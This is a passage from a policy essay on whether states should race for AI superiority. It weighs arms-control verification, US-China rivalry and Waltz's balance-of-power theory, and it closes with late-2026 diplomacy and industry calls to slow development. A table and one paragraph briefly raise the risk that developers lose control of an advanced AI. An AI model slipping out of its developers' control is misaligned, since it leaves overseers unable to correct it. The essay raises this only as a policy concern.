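The advocates' strongest reply is that if one side holds back, the other may become dominant. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI, so inspectors could detect it. Detection was more plausible for nuclear missiles, which satellites could count. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, point out that AI capabilities are hard to measure and change very quickly. Chips are easier to count, but a limit on chips would become less useful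 as developers learned to do more with fewer. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary pause for this reason, and think governments would break a treaty unless they feared force.

Political rivalry makes agreement harder still. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that American and Chinese aims for the world order are fundamentally at odds, and that each country wants AI partly to shape that order. The United States and the Soviet Union were also bitter rivals when they limited missile defences in 1972, but by then neither expected to win the arms race outright.

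Other analysts doubt that a lead would matter much. CNAS argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at a reasonable cost, and that this might sometimes prove unworkable. It also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley's. If these doubts are justified, the United States has less to gain from racing and China has less reason to attack, which weakens both the case for seeking superiority and the strongest objection to it. The worst situation would be one in which leaders wrongly believe that a small lead is decisive, because they might fight over it.

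### Which objections need Waltz's claim

| Objection to seeking superiority | Does it need Waltz's claim? |
|---|---|
| Rivals will sabotage or attack the leader | Partly: they need only distrust this particular leader |
| The leader will misuse its power over weaker states | Yes |
| The developers may lose control of the AI | No |
| A few people may seize power at home | No, though the American founders' argument supports it |
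| A lead would not be large or lasting enough to matter | No, and if true it makes the claim less relevant to AI |

The objection that seeking AI superiority would provoke sabotage seems to rest entirely on Waltz's theory, but Walt's explains it at least as well. Nobody expects Britain or Japan to bomb American data centres, although an American superintelligence would leave them as defenceless as America's rivals. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect sabotage from hostile great powers. Their argument would hold even if Waltz were wrong that unbalanced power alarms everyone, because China already distrusts the United States.

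Losing control of AI would be a danger even if every government trusted the leader completely. The danger might be smaller if one country were so far ahead that it could go slowly without being overtaken, which is Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead. Waltz's claim is compatible with that argument, but it implies that if the leader succeeded in controlling its AI, other countries would then have to worry about the leader.

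The objection that follows most directly from Waltz has received the least attention in this debate. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable to Chinese or Russian dominance, provided the United States remained a liberal democracy. They worry about Americans losing their freedom and about war with China. But the United States was a liberal democracy when it invaded Panama and Iraq. Weaker countries could therefore suffer even if the race caused no war, the AI stayed under control and American democracy survived.

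### Policy in late 2026

In May 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China calls it an AI dialogue, and the next exchange is due by November. The two governments have not announced any limit on what either may build. Mazarr's proposal that they promise not to attack each other's AI programmes would be a natural subject for the talks.

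Earlier that month Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. The heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The emphasis differs from his hopes in 2024, but the two positions are compatible, since a country that is ahead can slow down at less risk. If only American companies slowed down, though, they would use up the lead he had wanted democracies to keep.

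Trump has refused to slow AI development. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, and he promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). His administration's chip policy was less settled. Shortly before Xi's visit, CNAS (2026) listed whether and how to restrict China's access to the best chips among the major decisions still ahead.
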